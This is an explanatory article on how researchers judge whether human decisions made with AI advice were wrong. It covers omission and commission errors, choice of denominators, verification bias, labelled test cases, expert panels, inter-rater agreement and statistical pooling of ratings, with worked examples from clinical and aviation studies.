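# Deciding whether a human decision made with AI advice was wrong: reference standards and verification bias

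## What counts as a wrong decision when a person has AI advice

An AI-assisted decision is one that a person makes after receiving advice from software and remains responsible for. For example, a radiologist reads a mammogram on which software has marked suspicious areas, or a doctor enters a prescription and the software shows a warning about a drug interaction or fails to show one. Both the software and the person make mistakes, and hospitals, regulators and researchers want to know how often and in what way the two together get a case wrong.

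To judge whether a decision was wrong, researchers have to establish afterwards what the true state of the case was. The procedure whose result they treat as the truth is called the reference standard. It may be a biopsy, the verdict of a panel of experts, or what happened to the patient over the following two years. In this literature, "wrong" means wrong by the reference standard, which is narrower than the everyday sense. A radiologist who calls a healthy woman back for tests because of a shadow on her mammogram may have done exactly what good practice requires, but the decision still counts as a false positive.

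### Eight combinations

In the simplest setting, three yes-or-no facts describe a case: whether a problem is present, whether the AI flags the case, and whether the person acts. Acting means doing what a real problem would call for, such as recalling the patient, pressing a reset button, or leaving a harmful medicine off the prescription. The decision is wrong in four of the eight possible combinations.

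| True state | AI advice | Person | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Flag | Acts | Correct: a flagged problem caught |
| Problem | Flag | Does not act | Wrong override |
| Problem | Silence | Acts | Correct: the person catches what the AI missed |
| Problem | Silence | Does not act | Omission error |
| No problem | Flag | Acts | Commission error |
| No problem | Flag | Does not act | Correct: the person dismisses a false flag |
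| No problem | Silence | Acts | Unaided false alarm |
| No problem | Silence | Does not act | Correct: nothing to do, nothing done |

An unaided false alarm could also be called a wrong override, because the AI is right in that case too. It has its own name because there is no AI flag for the person to reject.

A computer log records the advice and the action but not the true state, so it shows only four combinations of advice and action, each of which includes both right and wrong decisions. Only a reference standard can separate the two. For example, when a person acts on a flag, the result may be a good catch or a commission error. When there is no flag and the person does nothing, the result may be an omission error or an ordinary case correctly left alone.

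The terms omission and commission follow *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid that monitored the systems. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the aid. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in enough detail to show the scoring. Over eight short flights, the students steered with a joystick and also watched gauges and a map, and 100 events called for a button press. The aid gave no prompt on six events and a false instruction on six more. The students who had it knew that it could err and that the gauges and map never did.

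Skitka counted an omission error only if the student made no response at all, because pressing even the wrong button showed that the student had noticed something. She counted a commission error if the student followed a false instruction. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. (The report elsewhere gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but a mean of 2.44 misses implies about 59%.) Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions. There is no comparable figure for the unaided group because those students received no instructions from an aid.

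Skitka defines an omission error as a person failing to notice a problem because the aid failed to detect it. The table leaves out the cause and records only that the aid and the person both missed the problem, which a study can score case by case. Establishing the cause requires a comparison group, like Skitka's unaided students, to show how many of the same problems people miss without the aid. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) makes a related point about automation bias, the tendency to let automated advice replace one's own checking. A pilot who follows a false navigation instruction may show automation bias if the instruments visibly contradict it, but not if no contrary evidence is available. The commission error is the same in both cases.

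A prescribing experiment supplies figures for all four kinds of wrong decision. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 medical students near the end of their degrees to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Each patient's list contained one medicine that was dangerous for that patient, and the rest were safe. In a third of the scenarios the system warned correctly, in a third it missed the dangerous medicine and warned about a safe one, and in the rest it did not check the medicines.

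Students missed the dangerous medicine in 77.8% of scenarios when the system gave no warning about it, and in 49.1% when they had no system at all. Most of the omission errors made with the system would therefore probably have happened anyway, and the missing warning added 28.7 percentage points. Students followed the false warning and withheld a safe medicine in 64.3% of scenarios. They overrode a correct warning in 8.3%, and in 5.3% of the scenarios with correct warnings they withheld a safe comparison medicine that had triggered no warning.

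Later authors use "omission" and "commission" less strictly. Lyell and colleagues call overriding a correct alert an "omission error" and withholding a safe medicine without a prompt a "commission error", which reduces four kinds of wrong decision to two. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, count any failure to react to a real target while using an alerting tool as an error of omission, whether or not the tool gave a prompt. Definitions of commission also vary. A short one quoted in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* covers any following of incorrect advice, whereas *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* restricts the term to clinicians who follow the advice despite having information that contradicts it. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring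 automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, require only that the person acted without checking other sources. A reader comparing two published "commission error rates" should first check what each study counted.

Some advice doesn't fit a yes-or-no scheme. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading how suspicious a mammogram looks. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers. These figures show a large effect of bad advice, but they are not omission or commission rates. A wrong category can be too high or too low, and calculating those rates would first require choosing the category at which a reader should act.

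### Rates and denominators

Each kind of wrong decision has a rate, which is a conditional probability. The vertical bar means "given":

- omission error rate = P(no action | problem, AI silent)
- commission error rate = P(action | no problem, AI flags)
- wrong override rate = P(no action | problem, AI flags)
- unaided false alarm rate = P(action | no problem, AI silent)

The omission error rate is the number of problems that both the AI and the person missed, divided by the number of problems that the AI missed. Calculating it requires knowing the true state of each case, both to recognise an error and to decide whether the case belongs in the denominator.

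Suppose a clinic has confirmed 20 problems that its AI did not flag, and staff missed 8 of them, for an omission error rate of 40%. Another ten unflagged cases, in which staff took no action, remain unconfirmed. If none of the ten contains a problem, the rate stays at 40%. If all of them do, it rises to 18 out of 30, or 60%. If staff had instead acted in those ten cases and all ten contained a problem, only the denominator would grow, and the rate would fall to 8 out of 30, about 27%. The true rate can therefore be higher or lower than the measured one. Similarly, if nobody checks the flags that staff dismissed, the correct dismissals are missing from the denominator and the measured commission error rate is too high. Verification bias is the error that results when the chance of confirmation depends on the advice or the decision.

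Perhaps for this reason, many studies divide by something easier to count. The experiment of Lyell and colleagues shows how much the choice matters. Students withheld a safe medicine after a false warning in 229 scenarios. The paper's counts allow at least five ways of turning that number into a percentage (the arithmetic after the first line is added here):

| Divide the 229 commission errors by | Count | Result |
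|---|---|---|
| Scenarios with a false warning | 356 | 64.3% |
| Scenarios where the student did as a warning advised, true or false | 539 | 42.5% |
| Scenarios with any warning, true or false | 694 | 33.0% |
| All scenarios, including those without the warning system | 1,018 | 22.5% |
| All medicines prescribed | 4,065 | 5.6% |

Only the first line is the commission error rate as defined above. The figures per action and per warning depend on the share of warnings that were true, which the researchers set at about half in this experiment. In a hospital where nine warnings in ten were false, both figures would be different even if every doctor behaved like these students. The figure per medicine is even odder, because a medicine that a student withheld was not prescribed.

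Cases, warnings and actions are easy denominators because a hospital can count them from a log without knowing the truth about any of them. Counting the errors still requires the truth, however, and the choice of denominator changes what the rate measures. An administrator who wants to know how many patients per thousand suffer a particular error should divide by patients. That rate doesn't show how well doctors catch the software's mistakes, because if those mistakes are rare, it will be low however many of them doctors miss. In Skitka's study, students with the aid missed 41% of the events that the aid did not flag, but those misses came to 2.4% of all events.

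The choice of which events to count can reverse a comparison. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, students without the aid outperformed those with it. In Skitka's NASA report, the aided students did better over all 100 events, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. The abstract's statement fits the events where the aid failed, while the report's totals also include the events where the aid was right, which were the majority.

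In *Under what influence*, a 2026 study of how AI advice changes clinicians' decisions, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues catalogue more than a dozen measures of reliance on AI and object to the conditional rates among them. These rates use only part of the data, so their confidence intervals are usually wider, and the researchers find them harder to interpret than rates over all cases. The first objection is correct, and it is serious for a good AI, which may have few silent failures. But dividing by all cases adds no information about what people do when the AI fails, because the number of failures stays the same.

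Campagner and colleagues also have a table of eight patterns, but theirs combines the person's first judgement, the AI's advice and the person's final decision, each marked right or wrong. Unlike the table above, it records whether the advice changed the person's mind. It does not record whether a problem was present, so when the AI's advice leads a clinician to abandon a correct answer, the table does not show whether the error was one of omission or commission.

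### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Medical studies usually describe a test or an AI with two conditional probabilities. Sensitivity is P(flag | problem), the share of real problems that it flags. Specificity is P(silence | no problem), the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone. Alberdi and colleagues note that the same two probabilities can describe the person and the tool together, with the person's final action in place of the flag.

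Predictive values are probabilities given the AI's output. Positive predictive value, P(problem | flag), is the chance that a flagged case contains a problem, and negative predictive value, P(no problem | no flag), is the chance that an unflagged case does not. Both depend on how common problems are. If an AI with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity reviews 1,000 cases and 100 of them contain a problem, it flags 90 of those and 90 of the 900 harmless cases, so its positive predictive value is 50%. If only 10 cases contain a problem, the same AI flags 9 of them and 99 harmless cases, and the value falls to about 8%. A user who dismisses most of its flags in the second setting may be behaving sensibly.

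Safety analysts want the error rates in conditional form because they estimate the risk of a whole system from the reliability of its parts, including the human ones. For each human step, they use a human error probability, the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for that error. An opportunity for an omission error is a problem on which the AI is silent. Analysts can then calculate how often the person and the AI together will miss a problem: (1 − sensitivity) × omission error rate + sensitivity × wrong override rate. At the rates from the prescribing experiment, students using a system that catches 90% of dangerous prescriptions would miss about 15% of them, against 49% with no system. On the same figures, any system that caught more than about 41% would reduce the misses. The calculation makes the doubtful assumption that people behave the same way whatever the quality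 of the system. Lyell and colleagues warn that users become worse at noticing failures as automation becomes more accurate, so an analyst would want the omission error rate measured with the system in use.

### Where the true state comes from

Calculating any of these quantities requires knowing which cases contained a problem. Researchers have four main ways of finding out. They can use test cases that are already labelled, as Lyell and colleagues did when they wrote one dangerous medicine into every scenario. They can ask a panel of experts to judge each case afterwards. They can follow cases over time to see whether a missed problem emerges. Or they can apply a confirming test such as a biopsy, though usually only to the cases that somebody found suspicious.

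## Scoring against cases that already carry a label

Laboratory studies usually use cases whose correct answer has already been established. Researchers show participants each case with AI advice and compare every decision with that answer. They also make sure the advice is wrong on some cases, which they call seeding errors, because participants can't make omission or commission errors without wrong advice.

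Researchers can seed errors by inventing the advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave radiologists BI-RADS suggestions from a simulated AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. For 12 of the next 40, the suggested category was wrong.

Another way is to collect the real mistakes of a working system. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham did this with a commercial AI tool. Their 60 test cases included 14 cancers that the tool missed and 14 healthy cases that it flagged. Ten readers read the cases without the tool, then with it six weeks later. On the cancers that the tool missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it, which is a median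 omission error rate of 61%.

The main strength of this design is that every case has a label, including the cases that nobody flags. Clinic staff would rarely have a reason to confirm a cancer that both the tool and the reader missed, but here it is counted. False flags that readers correctly dismissed are counted too.

Invented and real errors do not measure quite the same thing. In the Nottingham test set, readers working alone recalled most of the healthy cases that the tool would later flag, with a median specificity of 21% on those cases. Their specificity rose to 39% when the tool's false flags were on the screen. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because the AI session came second. But the low starting figure suggests that these mammograms contained something that looks like cancer to people as well as to software. A researcher who attaches a wrong category to an ordinary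 mammogram does not reproduce that difficulty. Invented advice helps isolate the effect of the advice itself, while a tool's real errors better show what its users will face. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives a similar reason for not applying the figures of Dratsch and colleagues directly to practice.

### An unnatural mix of cases

Problems are usually far more common in test sets than in a clinic. If five women in every thousand had cancer, a researcher would need about 76,000 mammograms to include 379 cancers. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, instead used 379 mammograms from women diagnosed with cancer within two years and 379 from women who stayed healthy. The researchers did not tell the radiologists that half the cases were cancers.

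The same mammograms had already gone through ordinary screening, which allowed a comparison:

| Who read the mammograms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening radiologists | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

Without AI, the study radiologists recalled about 33 of every 100 healthy women, compared with fewer than 2 in ordinary screening. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the radiologists gradually noticed how many cancers there were and became more willing to recall women. This is plausible, but the study radiologists were also different people from those in ordinary screening, and they did not have the earlier images and patient histories that normally help a reader dismiss a harmless finding.

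The artificial starting point could change the apparent direction of the AI's effect. In the study, the AI seemed to make radiologists miss more cancers because it drew their sensitivity down from 81% towards its own 69%. The original screening radiologists found only 61% of the cancers, so the AI would have raised their sensitivity if it had drawn them towards its own level in the same way.

The share of AI errors is usually unrealistic too. The Nottingham tool was wrong on 28 of 60 test cases, and the simulated system of Dratsch and colleagues on 12 of 40. Lyell and colleagues warn that people are worse at noticing failures when automation is more accurate. A radiologist who notices several AI mistakes within an hour has good reason to check the rest of its output. The measured omission error rate may therefore underestimate the rate in a clinic where the tool seldom fails.

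### The same decisions under two sets of labels

Some labels are more trustworthy than others. Lyell and colleagues invented their patients, which left little room for doubt about the correct answers. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues took their diagnoses from a cancer registry that relies on pathology. But often the label is only the opinion of an expert who looked at the same image as the participants, and another expert might have disagreed.

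Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, tested how much this matters by scoring the same decisions twice. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students with no medical training decided whether each of 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis. Every student did this once with an AI and once without, in random order, 28 days apart. In the AI session, students first gave their own diagnosis. They then saw the AI's diagnosis, its confidence and a heat map laid over the X-ray, and gave a final answer.

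The X-rays and the original labels came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a public repository. Its labels use the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which runs from grade 0 to grade 4. The researchers counted grade 0 as healthy and grades 2 to 4 as diseased, and they left out grade 1 images because that grade is too ambiguous. They chose 25 healthy and 25 diseased images so that the AI would be wrong on 15 of the 50, missing disease in 8 and wrongly flagging it in 7. They had trained the AI on other images from the same repository.

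A preliminary analysis showed that the labels, the students and the AI disagreed systematically on some images. A radiologist and two radiology residents therefore regraded all 50 images without seeing the old labels, the AI's output or the students' answers, and then discussed their disagreements. They graded 23 images as indeterminate (grade 1), 21 as diseased and 6 as healthy. The repository had labelled five of the 21 diseased images healthy, but none of the 6 healthy images diseased.

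| Labels used for scoring | Images | Correct without AI | Correct with AI | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | 50 | 60.4% | 65.3% | 1.23 (1.08–1.40) |
| New panel | 27 | 78.4% | 80.8% | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) |

The odds ratio compares the odds of a correct answer with and without AI, and a value of 1 means no difference. The AI clearly helped when answers were scored against the repository labels. When they were scored against the panel's grades, the main analysis could not rule out that the AI made no difference, although a secondary test comparing each student's two scores did find a gain.

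Of the 27 remaining images, 21 showed disease, so a student who answered "diseased" every time would have scored 77.8%. The higher percentages in the second row therefore don't mean that the students were better than they had seemed.

Most of the apparent benefit came from the 23 images that the panel could not classify. Judged by the repository labels, seeing the AI's answer on those images corrected 116 of the students' decisions and made 26 correct ones wrong. On the other 27 images, it corrected 68 and made 33 wrong. So the AI appeared most helpful where it moved students towards a label that three other readers did not endorse.

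### Over-reliance and the rule for indeterminate cases

Baltay and colleagues also measured over-reliance, meaning agreement with the AI when it is wrong. It made up 15.6% of all AI-assisted decisions under the repository labels and 7.8% under the panel's grades. The researchers separated two causes of this fall. Slightly more than half came from dropping the 23 indeterminate images, which lowered the figure to 11.4% with the old labels still in place. The rest came from relabelling the remaining images.

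These percentages are shares of all AI-assisted decisions. If we count only the decisions in which the AI was wrong, the paper's counts give rates of about 52% under the repository labels, 44% after the indeterminate images are removed, and 35% under the panel's grades. Students still relied on the AI less than the original scoring suggested, but 35% sounds much less reassuring than 7.8%.

Leaving out indeterminate cases is only one possible rule. The researchers also tried counting all 23 as healthy and counting all 23 as diseased. Under either rule, the AI no longer had a significant effect on accuracy, so that conclusion did not depend on leaving them out. The kind of error that students appeared to make did depend on the rule. The table restates the results as omission and commission errors, where the denominators are the number of relevant images multiplied by 51 students:

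| Rule for the 23 indeterminate images | Omission errors | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 107 of 306 (35%) | No opportunities |
| Count them as healthy | 107 of 306 (35%) | 247 of 459 (54%) |
| Count them as diseased | 533 of 1,020 (52%) | No opportunities |

The rows differ because each treats the indeterminate images differently. The AI flagged none of the six images that the panel judged healthy, so when the indeterminate images are left out, there are no false flags for a student to follow. It flagged nine of the indeterminate images. If the indeterminate images count as healthy, all nine flags are false and most of the students' over-reliance becomes commission error. If they count as diseased, the nine flags are correct, the 14 images the AI did not flag become missed disease, and all the over-reliance is omission error. The students' answers are the same in all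 three rows, so Baltay and colleagues do not treat the direction of error as a finding about behaviour.

The paper claims that the conclusions changed between two expert standards, not that either standard was the true one, although it calls the panel's verdict a "Platinum Standard". The panel's independent grades had a kappa of only 0.181 on the five-grade scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Images that had received the same three grades from the panel's members sometimes received different final grades after discussion. The members also gave higher grades on average than the repository, so they may simply have used a different threshold for disease.

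More extraverted students were less accurate by the repository labels, but by the panel's grades this association was no longer significant and pointed the other way. The researchers draw no conclusion about personality from this. The study was small, and novices' over-reliance rates are a poor guide to those of radiologists. The more general lesson is that the results depended on the labels, since the researchers held the people, images and AI output constant.

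### When the AI and the labels share a mistake

Wrong labels are especially harmful when researchers train the AI on the same source they use for scoring. Suppose a repository often records mild disease as healthy. An AI trained on it learns not to flag mild disease. A participant who agrees with the AI about a mislabeled case is then scored as correct, because the label contains the same mistake, while one who spots the disease is scored as raising a false alarm.

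For example, suppose an AI misses 20 diseased knees, and the labels record 10 of them as healthy. A reader misses 12 of the 20, including 8 of the mislabelled ones, so the reader's true omission error rate is 60%. But only 10 of the AI's misses are labelled as diseased, and the reader missed 4 of those, so the measured rate is 40%. The reader's other 8 errors count as correct decisions, and the 2 mislabelled knees that the reader caught count as false alarms that the AI did not prompt. Adding more readers would make the measured rate more precise but would not bring it closer to 60%.

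Baltay and colleagues considered whether the AI shared the repository's labelling mistakes, but they did not find such a bias. The AI matched the repository label on 17 of the 28 images where the panel disagreed with that label (61%), and on 18 of the other 22 (82%). An AI that had absorbed the repository's mistakes would be expected to match the disputed labels especially often. The panel changed five images from healthy to diseased, and the AI had flagged three of them as diseased. The other two show how the scoring can go wrong, because 51 decisions that agreed with the AI changed from correct to over-reliant once the panel's grades replaced the labels.

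This is weak evidence about AI systems in general. The researchers picked the images to give the AI nearly equal numbers of missed cases and false flags, which would hide any natural tendency to miss disease. A better test would use a random sample of the repository and a more consistent panel.

Some researchers avoid the word "accuracy" when they doubt their labels. *The explanation makes sense* (2026), a study of people classifying news articles with AI help, instead reports "alignment" with reference labels. When the AI's answer matched the label, participants' alignment rose from 68% before they saw the answer to 76% afterwards. When the AI's answer differed completely from the label, alignment fell from 26% to 18%. Participants therefore disagreed with most of these labels even before they saw the AI's answer. Those articles may have been hard to classify, or their labels may have been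 wrong, and an alignment score can't show which.

### When the AI declines to advise

If a designer can predict where an AI will be wrong, they can withhold its advice there. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this remedy in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians and 45 cases based on real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure, and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) could each be contributing to a patient's breathing trouble, and the clinician decided whether to give the standard treatment for each one.

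At least four physicians independently reviewed each patient's medical record and scored each condition from 1 (likely) to 4 (unlikely). The researchers averaged the scores and set the reference diagnosis with a cutoff of 2.5, which left no indeterminate cases. A patient with an average of 2.4 for pneumonia counted as having it and one with 2.6 counted as not having it, although the physicians were almost equally unsure about both. A clinician who withheld antibiotics from both would be judged wrong about the first patient and right about the second.

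Each clinician first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to either an AI that always showed its prediction or one that sometimes abstained and told them it "defers to you". The researchers used the stored answers to choose which 28 of the 135 predictions to withhold. Those 28 had an average accuracy of 10%. A hospital could not choose predictions this way, because it would need to know the diagnosis first. But the method let the researchers study how clinicians respond to abstention separately from how well a system chooses when to abstain.

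The results below concern only those 28 judgements:

| | No AI | AI advice shown | AI abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Because almost all the advice in the middle column was wrong, its 41% and 55% are close to an omission and a commission error rate. Abstention brought unneeded treatment back to the level without AI, but clinicians still missed about as many needed treatments as when the AI wrongly gave a low score. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the abstention as a sign that the condition was absent, even though everyone in that group had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this.

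The unaided cases always came first, so fatigue or a change of pace could explain part of the rise from 31% to 42%. Random assignment protects the comparison between the two AI groups from this problem, and their rates of missed treatment were almost equal.

Abstention also complicates the definition of an omission error. An AI can fail to flag a problem either by giving the condition a low score or by not scoring it at all. If a study counts both as "silence", its omission error rate mixes people's responses to a wrong score with their responses to no score, so abstention needs its own category of advice.

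### Choices to make before collecting decisions

A designer should first decide who sets the labels and what they may see. The labelers should not see the AI's output or the participants' decisions, and ideally the labels should not come from the source used to train the AI. Baltay and colleagues recommend that studies report how they built the reference standard, how well its experts agreed, and the direction of its errors. They also recommend splitting over-reliance into missed problems and false alarms.

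The designer also has to choose how many problems to include and how many AI errors of each kind. The number of different cases matters as much as the number of decisions. In the knee study, the omission error rate of 35% covers 306 decisions but only six images, so if the panel changed its mind about one image, that would affect a sixth of the denominator. Including spare cases of each kind is wise because a new panel may remove some, as happened with every false flag in the knee study's main analysis.

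Scoring participants' answers requires a fixed cutoff between acting and not acting. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, readers rated their suspicion on a scale. When the AI marked a harmless structure as an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated "unremarkable" fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. As with the BI-RADS ratings, this large shift in suspicion does not give a count of commission errors without such a cutoff.

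Researchers must also choose whether participants answer before they see the advice. An initial answer shows whether the AI changed a correct decision into a wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with AI advice in pathology, reports a rate of about 7% for automation bias "in its purest form". However, designers of AI tools also require a first answer to make people think for themselves, so a study that requires one may find fewer errors than would occur with a tool that shows its advice at once.

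The designer should write down the rule for indeterminate cases before seeing any results, and also report the results under the alternative rules. A researcher who chose the rule after seeing the knee data could report either that students made only omission errors or that most of their errors were commission errors. Jabbour and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, while Baltay and colleagues did not register their study.

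## Running an expert panel to judge decisions

For many decisions, no biopsy or registry entry can show whether the decision was right. If a patient with a cough receives an antibiotic and recovers, no later test will show whether the patient needed the drug. Researchers who study such decisions often ask a panel of experts to review the record, and they use the panel's verdict as the reference standard.

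Two large studies have used panels to judge the same AI tool at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. The tool, AI Consult, is built into the clinics' electronic record system and sends what the clinician has typed to OpenAI's GPT-4o language model. It then shows a green tick if there is no concern, a yellow bell that the clinician may open, or a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), physicians looked for errors in the written records. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) also followed patients for 14 days. In both studies, clinicians were randomly assigned to work with or without the tool.

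### Who sits on the panel

Most panels are small. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies, 63 of which gave the panel size. Of those 63 panels, 29 had two members, 18 had three, and the largest had nine.

How much a third or fifth member helps depends on how accurate the members are. If each expert misjudges 10% of cases, and they err independently, a three-member panel's majority vote will be wrong in 2.8% of cases and a five-member panel's in 0.9%. If each misjudges 40%, a three-member panel's majority vote will still be wrong in 35%.

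The two Kenyan studies used different kinds of panels. Korom and colleagues used 108 physicians from around the world, 29 of them from Kenya, and told them what resources the clinics had. Most visits had only one rater. Agweyu and colleagues used six family physicians, all registered in Kenya with at least ten years of experience there. A large panel can cover many visits and reduces the influence of any one member's habits, but local physicians are more likely to know which diseases are common and which treatments a clinic can offer.

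Panel members' ties to the tool may also affect their judgments. Penda's own quality team scored 99 responses from an earlier version of AI Consult and found none harmful. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu et al., 2026) reports a later review in which trained physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 records (7.8%) from July to September 2024. If that rate had applied to Penda's sample, the chance of finding none in 99 would have been about 3 in 10,000. The advice may have changed between the two periods, but the two groups of reviewers may also have had different ideas of harm.

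Some panels include the doctor who treated the patient. *A Novel Host-Proteome Signature for Distinguishing between Acute Bacterial and Viral Infections* describes a panel of the attending physician and two other specialists. This is reasonable for deciding what caused an infection, because the attending physician knows the patient. In a study of AI-assisted decisions, clinicians on such a panel would be judging their own work.

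A subtler version appears in *BV score differentiates viral from bacterial-viral co-infection in adenovirus PCR positive children*. Where only two experts had reviewed a child's record, the researchers counted the hospital's discharge diagnosis as a third vote. In a study of the accuracy of discharge diagnoses, this method would count the diagnosis as correct whenever one expert said "bacterial" and the other "viral", because the diagnosis itself would break the tie.

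### What the panel sees

Panels usually work from written summaries. In nine of the 81 studies Bertens and colleagues reviewed, the experts also saw original material such as X-ray images. Whoever writes a summary decides which facts matter, and the panel can't correct an omission it doesn't know about.

Researchers also have to decide what to hide from the panel. A panel establishing the true state of a case should not see the AI's output. If the study compares clinicians with and without the AI, the panel should not know which group a record came from. If the panel is judging whether a decision was reasonable when the clinician made it, it should not know what happened to the patient afterwards.

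Researchers differ in which test results they show the panel. Fifty-three studies in the review by Bertens and colleagues reported on blinding. In 32 of them, the researchers withheld at least one test result from the panel, and in 23 of those 32 they withheld the result of the test they were evaluating. In the other 21 of the 53, the panel saw all the test results.

Korom and colleagues did not tell their raters which group a visit belonged to, or that the study concerned an AI tool. When Agweyu and colleagues had a panel judge treatment failure, they removed the clinician's group from the summaries and did not show the panel the AI's output. They do not state that the panel was blinded when it rated the quality of the written records.

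### From separate ratings to one verdict

Panel members should first rate each case alone. Otherwise a confident or senior member can sway the rest, and nobody can later measure how much they disagreed. The host-proteome researchers hid each physician's label from the others for this reason, and used the label that at least two of the three chose.

A majority vote is easy to repeat, but it ignores the reasons behind the votes. If one member notices an abnormal blood result that the other two overlooked, the other two still outvote that member. Discussion lets the member point out the result, but it may also lead people to defer to a colleague. It can be inconsistent too, as in the knee X-ray study, where images with identical initial grades sometimes received different final grades.

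Agweyu and colleagues combined these methods to judge treatment failure. Two panel members reviewed each reported event independently, then discussed any disagreement, and a third decided if they could not agree. A tie-breaker decides only a few cases, but they are the hardest ones, so one person's threshold can strongly affect the verdicts on them. Allowing a verdict of "indeterminate" avoids forcing an answer but requires a rule for counting those cases.

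When two physicians rated the same visit, Korom and colleagues counted each rating as half a visit instead of combining the two into a verdict. This is adequate for comparing two groups of clinicians, but it doesn't establish whether a particular visit contained an error.

Readers often cannot tell which procedure a panel followed. Bertens and colleagues reviewed 81 studies, of which only 29 reported how they handled disagreements. In *The LEADING guideline*, Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues (2025) have since proposed 20 reporting standards for expert panels. They checked 30 published studies against these standards and found that 33% of the items were missing on average.

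### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases on which two raters give the same answer. This percentage can be high by chance. Two raters who each randomly call 5% of decisions wrong will agree on about 90% of them. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

Suppose two physicians each review the same 100 decisions:

| | B: wrong | B: not wrong | Total |
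|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| A: not wrong | 15 | 55 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 15 + 55 = 70 decisions, so observed agreement is 0.70. Each calls 30% of decisions wrong. If their answers were unrelated, both would say "wrong" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases and "not wrong" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so chance agreement is 0.58. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the raters achieved:

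kappa = (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.29

Kappa also depends on how common errors are. If the physicians had agreed on 35 wrong decisions and 35 right ones, observed agreement would still be 70%, but chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.40. Comparing kappas from two studies is therefore risky unless the studies found errors at similar rates.

In the study by Korom and colleagues, two physicians independently rated 1,387 of the 5,666 sampled visits. Kappa for whether an error was present ranged from 0.22 for treatment to 0.29 for diagnostic tests, much like the example. The researchers had trained the raters and given them model answers for every point on the five-point scale. Between 66% and 78% of paired ratings were within one point of each other, but two such raters could still disagree about whether there was an error, because a score of 2 counted as an error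 and a score of 3 did not.

Random disagreement among raters can inflate the error rate measured in each group while shrinking the difference between the groups. Suppose clinicians without AI make errors in 30% of visits and those with AI in 24%. If raters recognise 70% of the errors and wrongly find an error in 20% of the other visits, the measured rates will be 35% and 32%, and the difference will shrink from six points to three. Random disagreement would therefore tend to hide a benefit from the AI. It could create a false benefit only if the raters made different mistakes about the two groups.

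High agreement is no guarantee of accuracy either, because two raters can share a mistake.

### Pooling ratings with a statistical model

A majority vote gives every expert the same weight. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a method that estimates each expert's accuracy from the ratings themselves and weights the votes accordingly. It is a latent class model. In such models, as Bertens and colleagues describe them, several test results are functions of an unobserved disease status.

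The calculation starts with a provisional answer for each case, such as the majority vote. It then estimates how often each expert says "wrong" in cases where the provisional answer is "wrong", and how often they say it in cases where the provisional answer is "not wrong". Those estimates give a new probability that each decision was wrong, which replaces the provisional answer. The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing.

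For example, suppose the model estimates that 30% of decisions are wrong, that expert A classifies 90% of decisions correctly, and that B and C each classify 60% correctly. A calls a decision wrong, while B and C call it right. The two possibilities have these weights:

- wrong: 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0432
- right: 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0252

The probability that the decision was wrong is 0.0432 / (0.0432 + 0.0252), or 63%, even though the majority said it was right.

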